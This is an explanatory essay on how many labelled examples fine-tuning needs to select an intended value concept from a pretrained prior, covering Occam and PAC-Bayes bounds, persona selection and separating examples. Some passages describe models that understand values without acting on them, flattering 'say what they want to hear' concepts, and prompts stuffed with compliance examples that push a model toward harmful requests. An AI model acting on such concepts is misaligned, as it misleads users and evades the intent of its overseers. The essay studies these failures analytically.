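# How many examples it takes to select a value concept under a learned prior

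## Knowing a value concept and selecting it

Machine learning systems can learn a rule from examples labeled with the right answers, then apply it to new cases. Any finite set of examples fits many rules, so the rule a system learns also depends on how probable each rule was before the examples arrived. Computational learning theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much data learning takes, covers the case of a learner that starts with a probability for every candidate rule. The number of examples this learner needs grows with the logarithm of 1/p, where p is the starting probability of the right rule. If each example eliminates half of the remaining candidates, a rule that starts out a thousand times less probable needs about ten more examples.

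The result bears on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Companies train language models in two stages, first on an enormous body of text and then on a much smaller set of examples of good behaviour. People wrote most of the text, and much of it concerns what people want, regret, forbid and admire. So one might hope that the first stage makes the intended idea of good behaviour probable enough for a modest number of examples to select it. Whether this hope is justified depends on how large that probability is and on exactly what it is a probability of.

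### Twenty answers or three

If 2^20 (1,048,576) candidate rules are equally probable, and each answer to a yes-or-no question about the right rule eliminates half of those remaining, it takes twenty answers to leave only the right one. With a different prior, the right rule might start at probability 1/8 while the other 1,048,575 share the remaining 7/8. If each answer then eliminates half of the remaining probability, however many rules that removes, the total falls from 1 to 1/2, then to 1/4, then to 1/8, when only the right rule is left. Three answers are enough in this case, regardless of how many wrong rules share the 7/8.

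The number of answers needed to select a rule is a logarithm. An outcome of probability p carries log2(1/p) *bits* of information, so selecting a rule with prior probability 1/8 takes three bits, and selecting one with prior probability 1 in 2^20 takes twenty. Theorists often use the natural logarithm, whose unit is the *nat*. One nat is about 1.44 bits, so three bits is about 2.08 nats.

A *concept* is a rule that assigns a verdict to every case in some domain. For example, "even" is a concept over whole numbers that assigns yes to 4 and no to 7. A *value concept* assigns verdicts about which actions or outcomes are good, acceptable or preferable, such as "a reply is acceptable only if it does not mislead the person who asked". The concept the trainer intends is the *target*, and any other concept that fits the examples so far is a *competitor*. If the target is "even" and the trainer has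 shown only that 4 and 8 count, "multiple of four" is a competitor until the trainer shows that 6 also counts.

A concept's *prior* probability, or prior mass, is the probability it has before the labelled examples, like the 1/8 above. The *likelihood* is the probability that a concept gives to the examples actually seen: "multiple of four" gives probability 0 to the label "6 counts". The *posterior* is the concept's probability once the examples are in, so that "multiple of four" drops to 0 after the 6. Bayes' rule connects the three quantities, and for any two hypotheses it takes a simple form:

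posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the examples under one hypothesis divided by their probability under the other. Each independent piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, so the logarithms of these ratios add, which makes bits a convenient unit for measuring evidence.

Most evidence makes wrong candidates less likely without eliminating them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the alignment nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), works through an example in *How Much Evidence Does It Take?*. A lottery draws six balls from seventy, which allows 131,115,985 combinations. A box always beeps for the winning combination and beeps for a losing one a quarter of the time, so a beep has a likelihood ratio of 4 to 1, or two bits. Beeps from ten independent boxes supply twenty bits, but on average about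 125 losing combinations also set off all ten. (Yudkowsky rounds 4^10 down to a million and gets 131.) With fourteen boxes, or 28 bits, the odds are roughly 2 to 1 in favour of a combination that sets them all off. Getting the chance of error below 1% takes 34 bits, and about 27 of those are needed just to make the combination as likely to win as to lose.

The same pattern holds for the million rules when the questions aren't chosen for efficiency. Suppose each answer has an even chance of ruling out each wrong rule. If all the rules start with equal probability, after 27 answers the remaining wrong rules together have, on average, less than a hundredth of the right rule's probability. If the right rule starts with probability 1/8, this takes ten answers. The better prior reduces the number of answers needed by 17 because it reduces the information needed to identify the right rule from 20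 bits to three.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and preference labels

A language model learns its prior in *pretraining*, in which developers train a network to predict how a document continues from its opening: given "What is 347 × 28?" and the start of a worked solution, the network has to produce the rest. A network that has had only this training is a *base model*. In *The persona selection model* (2026), researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describe a story that the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed. In the story, a woman named Linda wants her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself, and David gives her a lukewarm reference. To continue a story like that, the researchers point out, a model has to represent what both characters believe and want.

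*Fine-tuning* is further training of the same network on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as several thousand dialogues in which an assistant answers questions helpfully. Developers often add *preference labels*, each recording which of two outputs a person judged better. For example, an annotator might mark a reply that recommends seeing a doctor about a skin rash as better than one that guesses at a diagnosis. In the calculation above, this label is one answer. It counts in favour of every value concept that ranks the two replies as the annotator did and against every concept that ranks them the other way, so it can't distinguish between concepts that agree about the pair.

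### Containing values and pointing to them

A model can contain all the information needed to predict what people value and still offer no way to use those values as a goal. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, illustrated this in *Alignment By Default* (2020) with the extreme case of a physical simulation that tracks every molecule in a group of people. The simulation predicts everything they do, including the choices their values influence, so in one sense it contains all the information about those values. But nobody could tell from the positions of the molecules whether an outcome is good by those people's values. That also requires what Wentworth calls the embedding, a specification of which pattern in the simulation counts as the values. He calls supplying that specification "pointing to" human values, and considers it the hard part because any sufficiently good predictor of the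 human world will contain the values anyway.

The argument also applies to concepts other than values. A molecular simulation of a forest contains trees in the same sense, but no list of them. Yet networks trained only for prediction often contain a single neuron, or a direction in the combined activity of a few neurons, that responds to trees. Wentworth took this as a reason to think that such networks might also contain a simple pointer to human values, and he gave some chance, though not a large one, that later training would select it unaided.

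Wentworth's distinction seems to translate into description length, the number of bits needed to specify a concept given everything the model already contains. If a concept corresponded to a single neuron in a network of 2^20 neurons, naming the neuron would take twenty bits, the same as picking one rule out of the million. In the molecular simulation, the description would be vastly longer, because it would have to define "person" and "wanting" in terms of particle positions before it could define values. The twenty bits are only an illustration, since Wentworth does not do this calculation and doubts that a single neuron would represent values. If shorter descriptions get more probability, then a concept that takes few bits to specify has a high prior.

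Wentworth's follow-up, *The Pointers Problem*, shows how labels can go wrong even when people give them sincerely. An AI system shows people pictures from different possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. In some of these worlds, a genocide is under way in an obscure country. People rank a world low if its pictures include mass graves, but otherwise they don't notice the genocide. Their rankings fit "avoid mass killing that reaches the news" at least as well as "avoid mass killing". The system could therefore have every fact about the victims and still select the wrong concept.

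The same essay raises the more awkward problem that people's values concern things in their own picture of the world, some of which may not exist. Someone might care whether ghosts are happy. If there are no ghosts, it is unclear what that person's values imply about the actual world, or whether they imply anything. The calculation with the million rules assumed that one of the rules was right. For human values this may be an idealisation, and a trainer who wants to count examples has to settle on a definite target first.

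### Predicting with a concept and acting on it

Even if someone finds the pointer, the system might not act on what it points to. Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) distinguished three things: an AI understanding human values, people having a specification of those values that they can consult, and the AI having those values as its own aims. Barnett argued that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, had gone a long way towards supplying the specification, since a person could ask it whether an outcome was good and would usually get a sensible answer. Understanding alone would not have supplied one, because a system that understands values might lie about them or stay silent. Barnett expressly did not argue that GPT-4 cared about bringing about good outcomes.

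MIRI's 2017 technical agenda, which Barnett quotes, had stressed the same gap. It said that designers need a system that can work out the intended goals, and that they must also build it to pursue those goals. It compared this to evolution. People have learned that natural selection made sex pleasurable because it leads to reproduction, but they still use contraception.

The gap between knowing a value concept and selecting it is easy to see in language models, because pretraining constantly requires them to use a concept to predict text that violates it. To predict David's lukewarm reference for Linda, a model needs some representation of what he owes her and has to predict that he falls short of it. To continue a swindler's patter convincingly, it needs a concept of honesty to get the lies right. So the probability that a model uses a concept in predicting text can be close to 1 while the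 probability that the fine-tuned model acts on that concept is small.

The prior mass that matters for fine-tuning is the probability, before the labelled examples have had any effect, that the concept is the one the trained model will act on. This can be much lower than the share of predictions in which the concept plays a part. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a concept of honesty plays a part in 99% of the predictions to which it is relevant, but the base model gives a probability of only one in a thousand to an assistant that decides by that concept. If 99% were the prior, the examples would have to supply only about 0.015 bits. With the relevant prior of one in a thousand, they have to supply about ten bits, and only this second figure bears on the number of training examples.

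In *The persona selection model*, Anthropic researchers describe this prior as a probability distribution over *personas*, the characters a model learns to simulate in pretraining. The distribution includes hypotheses about the Assistant, the character whose lines the model produces when a user talks to it. For example, the Assistant might be helpful, rude or manipulative. Each training example pairs an input with an output, raising the probability of the hypotheses under which the Assistant would give that output and lowering the probability of the others. This is Bayes' rule applied to characters, which differ partly in their value concepts. *Are we aligning the model or just its mask* applies the account to preference labels, where annotators who pick the better of two outputs also implicitly pick a persona.

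If the account is right, acting is closer to predicting than it first appears. Anthropic's *Persona selection model*, a short summary of the same idea, describes the Assistant before fine-tuning as pure roleplay and says this remains basically true afterwards. A model would then act on a concept exactly when the character it plays as the Assistant uses that concept to decide. If many other characters the model plays think in terms of the concept, that would show that the model has the concept available, but rather little about the Assistant.

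The account may well be incomplete. The Anthropic researchers are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the persona explains, and they leave open whether there are sources of agency outside it. Fine-tuning also teaches things that no pretrained character knew, such as the syntax Anthropic's models use to call software tools. It leaves a distribution over characters rather than a single fixed one, and a prompt can shift that distribution again. The researchers use this to explain why filling a prompt with examples of the Assistant complying can make it comply with a harmful request as well. A more basic doubt is that fine-tuning changes a network's weights in many small steps that improve its score on the training data, and no step explicitly multiplies a prior by a likelihood. The logarithm is exact for an ideal Bayesian learner, but whether it holds for a real model is a hypothesis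 that experiments can test.

Learning theory gives explicit bounds on how the number of examples depends on the target's prior mass. But no theorem gives the prior mass of the intended value concept in an actual pretrained model, and guesses could span an enormous range. If the mass is one in a thousand, selecting the target takes about ten bits of information, which a handful of well-chosen labels could provide. If it is 2^-1000, selecting the target takes a thousand bits. Collecting enough labels for that is still not hopeless, provided they distinguish the target from the concepts that most resemble it.

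## Bounds on the number of examples for a given prior

A label supplies a full bit only if it has an even chance of ruling out a wrong concept, and labels on ordinary cases rarely do. The target concept and its closest competitors agree on most questions people ask an assistant, so each randomly chosen example carries little information about which of them is right. Learning theorists deal with this by setting an error the trainer will tolerate and calculating how many random examples are enough to get below it.

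### The Occam bound

Suppose a trainer draws N cases independently from a fixed source, such as users' questions, and labels each with the target's verdict. The *error* of a concept f, written err(f), is the probability that f and the target disagree on a new case from the same source. The danger is that a concept with high error could fit all N examples by chance.

Any particular bad concept is unlikely to fit many random examples. If a concept f has error ε, it agrees with the target on one random case with probability 1 − ε and on N random cases with probability (1 − ε)^N, which is at most e^(−εN). A concept that is wrong about 1% of cases fits 100 random examples with probability 0.37 and 1,000 with probability about 1 in 23,000. But the learner chooses among many concepts. If 2^20 of them are each wrong about 1% of cases, then on average about 45 fit all 1,000 examples, and the learner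 may pick one of those.

Let δ be the total probability of being misled that the trainer accepts, say 5%. To control all the concepts at once, the proof gives each concept f a share δ·p(f) of this probability, where p(f) is the concept's prior mass. Setting e^(−εN) equal to δ·p(f) and solving for ε gives the threshold (ln 1/p(f) + ln 1/δ)/N. If the error of f is above this threshold, f fits the whole sample with probability at most δ·p(f).

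The last step uses the *union bound*, which is the fact that the probability of at least one of several events is no more than the sum of their probabilities. Prior masses add up to at most 1, so the shares add up to at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, therefore, every concept f that fits all N examples satisfies

err(f) ≤ (ln 1/p(f) + ln 1/δ) / N

Theorists call this the Occam bound, after *Occam's Razor* (1987) by Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, who proved that any fast method of finding a nearly shortest hypothesis that fits the observations is also a fast learning algorithm. The proof above follows *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* by Chan and Cotterell (2026). They point out that dividing δ among concepts in proportion to their prior mass lets the bound cover infinitely many concepts, which equal shares could not do.

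To get the error below 1% with 95% confidence (ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05), a concept with prior mass 2^-100 needs about 7,230 examples, and one with prior mass 2^-10 needs about 990. The first is about 10^27 times less probable than the second but needs only about seven times as many examples. A concept with prior mass 2^-1000 would need about 69,600.

Each extra bit requires ln 2/ε examples, which is about 69 here, compared with one answer in the calculation with the million rules. A concept that is wrong about 1% of cases has a 99% chance of agreeing with each random example, so it takes about 69 examples to reduce its chance of agreeing with all of them to a half.

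The p(f) in the bound is the prior mass of the concept the learner returns, which may not be the target. To get a number of examples for a given target, the trainer must also assume that the learner returns a concept with at least as much prior mass as the target. This holds for a learner that always returns the most probable concept that fits the examples, because the target always fits them.

Gradient descent, which developers use to fine-tune models through small weight changes, has no such guarantee. The bound still holds for it, because this family of bounds doesn't constrain how a hypothesis is selected (*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, 2026). This partly answers the worry that fine-tuning never explicitly applies Bayes' rule. But if gradient descent selects a concept of prior mass 2^-5000 when the target has 2^-100, then 7,230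 examples guarantee only that the error is below 48%. So the remaining doubt about real models is whether fine-tuning prefers concepts with high prior mass.

For a concept chosen before anyone draws the examples, the whole allowance δ goes to that one concept, and 300 examples without a mistake are enough. A test on held-out data works this way, and *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) recommends such tests for reporting a classifier's performance. The other 6,930 or so examples in the calculation for 2^-100 are needed because the same examples are used both to choose the concept and to test it. A developer can therefore check a finished model's error on familiar kinds of cases with relatively few examples, whatever the prior was, though the prior affects whether training produces a model that passes.

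### Labels that contain mistakes

Two annotators may disagree about which reply to a question about a skin rash is better, and then no concept fits every label. McAllester (2003), in *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection*, gives a version of the bound for this situation. With probability at least 1 − δ, every concept f satisfies

error of f ≤ training error of f + √((ln 1/p(f) + ln 1/δ) / 2N)

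Here both errors count disagreements with the labels. To get the square root down to 0.01 with δ = 0.05, a concept of prior mass 2^-100 needs about 361,600 examples and one of 2^-10 needs about 49,600, both fifty times as many as with perfect labels. More are needed because a concept with an error of 21% will often get only 20% of a thousand examples wrong by luck, whereas a concept with an error of 1% will hardly ever get none wrong.

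Most of these extra examples are unnecessary if the labels are nearly clean. Langford gives a sharper inequality that depends on the training error. It implies that a concept of prior mass 2^-100 that disagrees with 1% of its training labels needs about 37,900 examples for the same margin of one percentage point.

He also gives a small example of how the prior affects the error range. A rule that always predicts "no rain" is wrong on 38 of 100 days. If the forecaster fixed the rule in advance, its true error lies between 0.30 and 0.47 with 90% confidence. If the forecaster gave the rule a prior mass of 0.1 and then picked it by looking at those 100 days, the range at the same confidence widens to between 0.26 and 0.51.

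More examples average out random mistakes but not consistent ones. Annotators who never notice an unreported genocide, as in Wentworth's example, will give thousands of labels that fit "avoid mass killing that reaches the news". The bound then guarantees only that the learner agrees with those annotators.

### Pooling the mass of similar concepts

The Occam bound assumes that the learner selects one concept, but on the persona account a fine-tuned model ends up with a distribution over characters. *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems* (McAllester, 1999) extends the guarantee to learners that produce a distribution over concepts. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning that with probability 1 − δ the learner's error is small.

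Let P be the prior and let Q be the distribution that the learner arrives at after training. For each new case, the learner draws a concept from Q and gives its verdict. In place of ln 1/p(f), the bound has the *KL divergence* of Q from P, a measure of how far training has moved the learner:

KL(Q‖P) = the average of ln(Q(f)/P(f)) over concepts f drawn from Q

It is zero if Q equals P, and it grows as Q concentrates on concepts that had little prior mass. In a form that follows from Langford's statement of the theorem, with probability at least 1 − δ every distribution Q satisfies

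average error of Q ≤ average training error of Q + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln((N+1)/δ)) / 2N)

If Q puts all its probability on one concept f, the divergence is ln 1/p(f), and the result is the Occam bound for noisy labels with a small extra term, ln(N+1). If every concept in Q fits all the examples, the square root disappears as before, and the average error is at most (KL(Q‖P) + ln((N+1)/δ))/N.

Now take a set A of good concepts and let Q be the prior restricted to A. This means that Q(f) is P(f)/P(A) for each concept in A and zero for all others, where P(A) is the total prior mass of the set. The ratio Q(f)/P(f) equals 1/P(A) for every concept in A, so the average of its logarithm is simply

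KL(Q‖P) = ln 1/P(A)

McAllester uses this identity in a proof, and his original theorem covered this kind of restricted prior. The number of examples depends on the combined mass of the set, even if each member has very little mass.

For instance, "a reply is acceptable only if it does not mislead the person who asked" might have 2^20 versions that differ over borderline cases, such as whether rounding 347 to 350 is misleading. If each version has prior mass 2^-100, together they have 2^-80. If they all fit the examples, about 6,730 examples are enough to bring their average error below 1%, compared with 7,230 for a single version. Pooling the prior mass lowers the number by about 1,390, but the ln(N+1) term raises it by about 880.

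Pooling makes the theory more plausible for human values. Nobody has one exact formula for honesty in mind, and a trainer who would accept any of a large family of concepts can count the prior mass of the whole family. But competing concepts can be pooled in the same way, and "say what the person wants to hear" presumably has many versions too.

If two descriptions give the same verdict on every case, they are the same concept, and their probability masses add with no extra term. Chan and Cotterell use a practical version of this for computer programs, treating pieces of code as equivalent if their outputs match on a fixed sample of inputs and summing their probabilities.

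The same identity also applies to the Bayesian learner. With error-free labels, its posterior is the prior restricted to the set of concepts that fit. The bound applies to this posterior because it holds for every Q at once, including one that depends on the sample. The set always contains the target, so its prior mass is at least the target's. A learner that draws its verdicts from the posterior therefore needs no more than about 8,130 examples for a target of prior mass 2^-100, at the same ε and δ, with no separate assumption about which concept it will settle on.

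### How much prior mass a guarantee requires

In *How Good is PAC-Bayes at Explaining Generalisation?*, Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025) start from a desired guarantee and derive the prior mass it requires. They prove that, for most PAC-Bayes bounds in the literature, the best possible guarantee depends only on how the prior distributes its mass over levels of training error. The number of parameters in the network and the structure of the set of predictors matter only through their effect on that distribution.

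A prior's average error is a poor guide to the error bound it gives. One example has 500 training cases and two predictors, one perfect and the other wrong half the time. A prior that splits its mass equally between them has an average error of 25%, yet it gives an error bound of 6.2%. A prior concentrated on a single predictor with 10% error gives a bound of only 15.5%, because training cannot shift its mass to a better predictor. Similarly, a base model that often behaves badly could be a better starting point than a uniformly mediocre one, if the first puts substantial mass on the target.

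Their main calculation uses a bound by the statistician Olivier Catoni. To guarantee an error of at most G from N examples, the prior must put a mass of roughly e^(−2G²N)/δ on predictors whose training error is not much above G. Solving the square-root bound for the prior mass gives a similar result. For a guarantee of 1.5% error from 60,000 examples, with δ = 0.035, at least 5.3 × 10^-12 of the prior (about 37 bits of improbability) must lie on predictors with a training error below 1.65%.

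Picard-Weibel and colleagues consider this a demanding condition and illustrate it with MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits. Random guessing would get below 1.65% error with a probability of less than 10^-50000. A prior that already sorted the images perfectly into ten groups, and only guessed which digit each group was, would assign good predictors a probability of 2.8 × 10^-7, which is more than enough. But if it sorted them into twenty groups and guessed the labels, that probability would be only 1.9 × 10^-20, which is too little. So a prior can capture nearly all the structure of the data and still fail because it assigns too little probability to the right labels. A model is in a similar position if it contains a value concept but gives it little chance of being the one it acts on.

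The condition is necessary only for getting the guarantee from that particular bound, and a learner may do well without any guarantee. The paper acknowledges that tighter bounds need weaker conditions. If the learner makes no mistakes on the 60,000 examples, the Occam bound gives the same guarantee for a concept with a prior probability of only about 2^-1300. The exact threshold is therefore much less certain than the general lesson that these bounds give a good guarantee when the prior is good but can't explain where the good prior came from. For a language model, the explanation would have to come from pretraining.

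### Fixing the prior before the labels

All these bounds hold for any prior chosen independently of the labelled examples. Langford puts "prior" in quotation marks because it need not express anyone's beliefs. A badly chosen prior weakens the guarantee but does not make it false.

The earlier example shows why. Of the 2^20 concepts that are each wrong about 1% of cases, about 45 fit 1,000 examples by luck. Suppose the trainer picks one of the 45 after seeing the examples and assigns it prior mass 1. The formula then gives an error of at most 0.3%, although the concept is wrong about 1% of cases. The proof fails because different samples would give the full allowance δ to different concepts, and those allowances add up to far more than δ. If the trainer instead fixes a prior of 2^-20 for each concept before seeing the examples, the formula gives a bound of 1.7%, which is correct.

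A pretrained model can meet the condition, since developers usually finish pretraining before they collect the labels for fine-tuning. *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses a prior centred on the pretrained model, so the KL divergence measures how far fine-tuning moves the model from its pretrained behaviour. The guarantee still holds if the pretraining text contains a lot of moral argument, or even other people's preference labels. It would fail if that text contained the same labelled examples, or if a developer tried several base models on the examples and kept the best one. When fine-tuning has several stages, the model at the end of one stage can serve as the prior for the next, but then only the new labels count as examples.

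Researchers often do something similar deliberately, by splitting a dataset, training a prior on the first part and computing the bound on the second. This is valid, but Picard-Weibel and colleagues doubt that it achieves much, because nearly all the learning happens while training the prior. They compared fourteen published guarantees of this kind with those from using the second part as an ordinary test set, and the test-set guarantee was better in thirteen cases.

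A pretrained model is a single set of weights, so treating it as a prior also requires choosing a distribution over concepts for it to represent. One can centre a distribution on the weights, as above. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* instead gives more prior mass to weight changes that take fewer bits to describe. Both choices are legitimate for proving a bound, but they can assign very different masses to the same fine-tuned model, so "the prior mass of the target" has no definite value until one specifies the prior.

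### Language models as priors over prompts and programs

The difficulty is smaller if the learner chooses a piece of text, because a language model assigns a probability to any text. Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, used this to study prompts, the instructions given to a model. They used a language model's probability for each prompt as its prior mass and applied the PAC-Bayes bound to the prompt found by a search. For a single prompt, the KL divergence is the logarithm of one over its probability, so a prompt gets a good guarantee if it works well on the training data and the language model gives it a high probability. Their bounds for image classification were often within a few percentage points of the measured error, but they relied on large datasets, one with about 10,000 examples.

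Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, tried the same approach with only 150 to 300 examples. They used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to classify online comments as hate speech or not, with a public dataset of labelled comments. They improved the prior by giving the language model introductory text before it scored each prompt. One such text was a short description of the task. Another came from an optimiser that searched for text that made several successful prompts from an earlier run more probable. Some of the task prompts came from an automated search for either high accuracy or the lowest bound. The bounds hold with 90% confidence.

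| Task prompt | Introductory text for the prior | ln 1/p (nats) | Test error | Bound on error | Bound at equal sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | None | 39.6 | 0.145 | 1.977 | 0.818 |
| Written by hand | Task description | 26.9 | 0.145 | 1.497 | 0.644 |
| Optimised for accuracy | Task description | 83.3 | 0.141 | 1.630 | 0.953 |
| Optimised for the bound | None | 44.5 | 0.149 | 0.882 | 0.734 |
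| Optimised for the bound | Task description | 17.4 | 0.112 | 0.468 | 0.468 |
| Optimised for the bound | From earlier prompts | 28.9 | 0.104 | 0.695 | 0.587 |

A bound above 1 is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 100%. The search evaluated some prompts on more examples than others, so the last column recalculates each bound with the same number of examples for a fairer comparison.

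The prompt "Is this hate speech?" had the best error bound, 0.468, with a negative log prior probability of 17.4 nats, or about 25 bits. The search for accuracy alone found a long sentence listing race, religion and other characteristics. It had the lowest training error, 8.7%, but the language model assigned it such a low probability that its bound was close to useless, and it was wrong on 14.1% of new comments. The theory predicts this pattern, but the evidence is thin because the confidence intervals for all the test errors overlap. Even the best bound guarantees only an error of at most 46.8%, slightly better than a coin toss, for a prompt whose measured error is 11.2%.

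"Is this hate speech?" expresses a small value concept, so the 25 bits are a rare measurement of the information needed to select one. They probably overstate the information needed for the concept itself, because they cover only one wording. The theorem in Madras and colleagues also allows pooling, with a learner that spreads its choice evenly over k prompts. This reduces the KL divergence by ln k if the prompts are equally probable, but the experiments used k = 1. The 25 bits also describe how likely someone is to write an instruction, given a description of the task, and not how likely a fine-tuned model is to act on the concept when nobody mentions it.

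Chan and Cotterell used language models as priors over computer programs and let the learner choose which cases to ask about. If every answer is guaranteed to provide at least γ bits, the learner stops after about (1/γ)·log2(1/p) answers, where p is the prior mass of the target. At one bit per answer, a target of prior mass 2^-100 needs about 100 labels instead of 7,230. The learner still needs thousands of unlabelled cases to choose from, because the guarantee on its error depends on how many there are. It can also stop at the wrong program, which happens exactly when another program with more prior mass than the target fits every answer.

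The experiments tested six fairly small models (3 to 32 billion parameters) on identifying 1,114 Python functions from inputs and outputs. The chosen questions carried between 0.70 and 0.99 guaranteed bits each, compared with 0.31 to 0.52 for questions chosen at random or for variety. The priors did less well, and between 34% and 63% of runs ended on a wrong program, depending on the model. For every model, the program with the highest initial probability was correct far less often than that probability implied. A real language model can thus assign high probability to the wrong concept, which the labels then have to overcome. The stronger models in the comparison did better, so the figures may not apply to much larger ones.

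### Unfamiliar cases and rare mistakes

All these numbers of examples are sufficient, but a learner may need far fewer. Langford proves that the Occam bound can't be improved by much in general, because for any prior there is a learning problem in which it is almost exact. In that problem, many concepts make their mistakes independently of one another. If the concepts mostly make the same mistakes, the union bound counts the same failure many times, and the learner needs fewer examples than the bound gives.

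The bounds also count examples and ignore computation. *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (Singhal, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) stresses that a problem can need relatively few examples but a great deal of computation. For instance, there are 2^120 programs of 20 characters from an alphabet of 64. By the Occam bound, about 8,620 examples are enough to pick one with an error below 1%, but checking every program is infeasible. The paper uses a language model to propose likely programs and then keeps those that do well on the data. Pretraining here shortens the search, which is a different benefit from reducing the number of examples.

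Examples must also be counted carefully, because the proofs assume they are drawn independently. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2024), Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues computed the first informative bounds of this type for language model pretraining. They counted each document as one example because the words within a document depend on one another. By the same reasoning, ten replies from a single conversation do not count as ten independent examples.

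A more serious restriction for value concepts is that err(f) covers only new cases from the same source as the training cases. If a company trains a model on short chats and then has it manage someone's email and bank account for hours at a time, a guarantee about the chats doesn't apply to that work. Chan and Cotterell state this restriction on their own bound, and their evaluation shows its effect, since an automated tester can find a counterexample among inputs that the source rarely produces.

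Even on familiar cases, a low error doesn't identify the target. A learner with a certified error of at most 1% may have selected a competitor that gives the wrong verdict in one case out of 200, or about 5,000 times in a million conversations. The bound counts these errors equally, whether they are disputes about rounding or the few conversations in which someone asks for help with a poisoning. If a competitor differs from the target only on cases that the source never produces, its error is zero, and no number of examples from that source will rule it out.

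## Competing concepts and the evidence that separates them

Comparing the target with one competitor at a time makes it easier to see which examples help rule that competitor out. A bound on error can't show this because it doesn't distinguish between mistakes. The comparison uses Bayes' rule in odds form and requires the prior odds and an estimate of how often the two concepts disagree.

### Adding up the evidence

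Suppose a company wants its model to prefer replies that don't mislead the person who asked. The competitor prefers replies that the person would like to hear. Annotators look at pairs of replies and mark the better one, and they mark the wrong one 20% of the time, whatever the pair. Before any labels arrive, the competitor is 1,000 times more probable than the target. (All these figures are invented.)

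If the labels are independent once the concept is fixed, Bayes' rule in logarithms is a sum:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + sum of the log-likelihood ratios

The log odds of the target against the competitor start at log2(1/1000), or −9.97 bits. The two concepts become equally probable when the labels have added 9.97 bits in the target's favor.

Most labels do not help distinguish a concept that favors accurate replies from one that favors welcome replies. If one reply is both accurate and welcome and the other is neither, the two concepts assign the same probability to whichever reply the annotator marks, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0. The odds change only with a *separating example*, a case on which the target and the competitor imply different verdicts. For instance, someone asks for an opinion of their novel, and one reply points out that the plot makes no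 sense while the other praises it.

If the annotator marks the honest reply, that label has probability 0.8 under the target and 0.2 under the competitor. The ratio is 4, which adds two bits of evidence for the target. If the annotator marks the praise, the ratio is 1/4, which subtracts two bits. When the annotators' standard is the target, they mark the honest reply 80% of the time, so a separating example adds 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 bits on average.

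If 5% of the pairs separate the two concepts, the average example adds 0.06 bits. Even odds then take 9.97/0.06, or about 166 examples. For the target to be 99% probable, the odds must reach 99 to 1, which is another 6.63 bits and brings the total to about 277 examples. In general,

examples for even odds ≈ log2(competitor's prior advantage) / (share of separating examples × average bits per separating example)

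Luck makes a big difference at these sizes. Since 4^5 is 1,024, the target draws level with its competitor once the labels in its favour outnumber those against it by five. Only about half of all possible training sets with 166 examples reach that point, and only about half of those with 277 give the target a probability of 99%. A 95% chance of reaching 99% takes about 570 examples.

Label errors also increase the number of examples needed. If annotators are wrong 40% of the time, a separating example adds only 0.12 bits of evidence on average, and reaching even odds takes about 1,700 examples.

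### The share of separating examples

The next table repeats the calculation for different shares of separating examples, with labels that are wrong 20% of the time. In the last column, the competitor starts out a million times more probable than the target.

| Share of separating examples | Even odds, competitor 1,000 times more probable | 99% confidence, same competitor | Even odds, competitor 1,000,000 times more probable |
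|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (every example chosen) | 9 | 14 | 17 |
| 5% | 166 | 277 | 332 |
| 1% | 830 | 1,383 | 1,661 |
| 0.1% | 8,300 | 13,800 | 16,600 |
| 0% | Never | Never | Never |

The number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the prior odds favouring the competitor, and is inversely proportional to the share of examples on which the concepts disagree. If the prior already favours the competitor by 1,000 to 1, making it another thousand times more probable only doubles the number of examples. Cutting the share from 5% to 0.1% multiplies the number by fifty. At a 5% share, the prior would have to favour the competitor by 10^150 to 1 to require as many. A trainer who is unsure how strongly the prior favours the competitor, but can find more cases on which the concepts disagree, should therefore usually look for those cases.

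In the last row, every likelihood ratio is 1, so the competitor is still 1,000 times more probable than the target after a million labels. The prior alone determines which concept the learner selects, and the learner would select the target only if the prior favoured it.

When there are several competitors, each loses probability relative to the target at its own rate, so the last one ruled out may not be the one that started out most probable. Suppose a second competitor starts out only as probable as the target but disagrees with it on 0.1% of pairs. Reaching odds of 99 to 1 against it takes about 5,500 examples, twenty times as many as for the first competitor, although the first started out a thousand times more probable. The tolerated error ε in the Occam bound corresponds to this share of pairs, and concepts that disagree with the target less often than ε count as good enough.

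### Separating examples in trained networks

All this describes an ideal Bayesian learner. Several experiments have trained real networks on data with a controlled share of separating examples, so we can check whether a better prior reduces the number of these examples a network needs.

In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa, an early language model for analysing text, to sort sentences into two classes. In one task, every sentence in the first class had a main verb ending in "-ing" and contained the word "the", and no sentence in the second class had either feature, so a rule about grammar and a rule about a single word both fitted the data perfectly. They then replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the roughly 10,000 training sentences with ones that fitted only the grammatical rule.

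Over twenty tasks of this type, models pretrained on a billion words generally switched to the grammatical rule with between 10 and 30 separating sentences. Models pretrained on 10 million or 100 million words switched with between 30 and 100, and those pretrained on a million never fully switched. The public version of RoBERTa, pretrained on about 30 billion words, sometimes used the grammatical rule with no separating sentences. Yet in separate tests, most of the weaker models could learn each rule well when only that rule fit the examples. Further pretraining therefore changed which rule the models tended to use, long after they could represent both.

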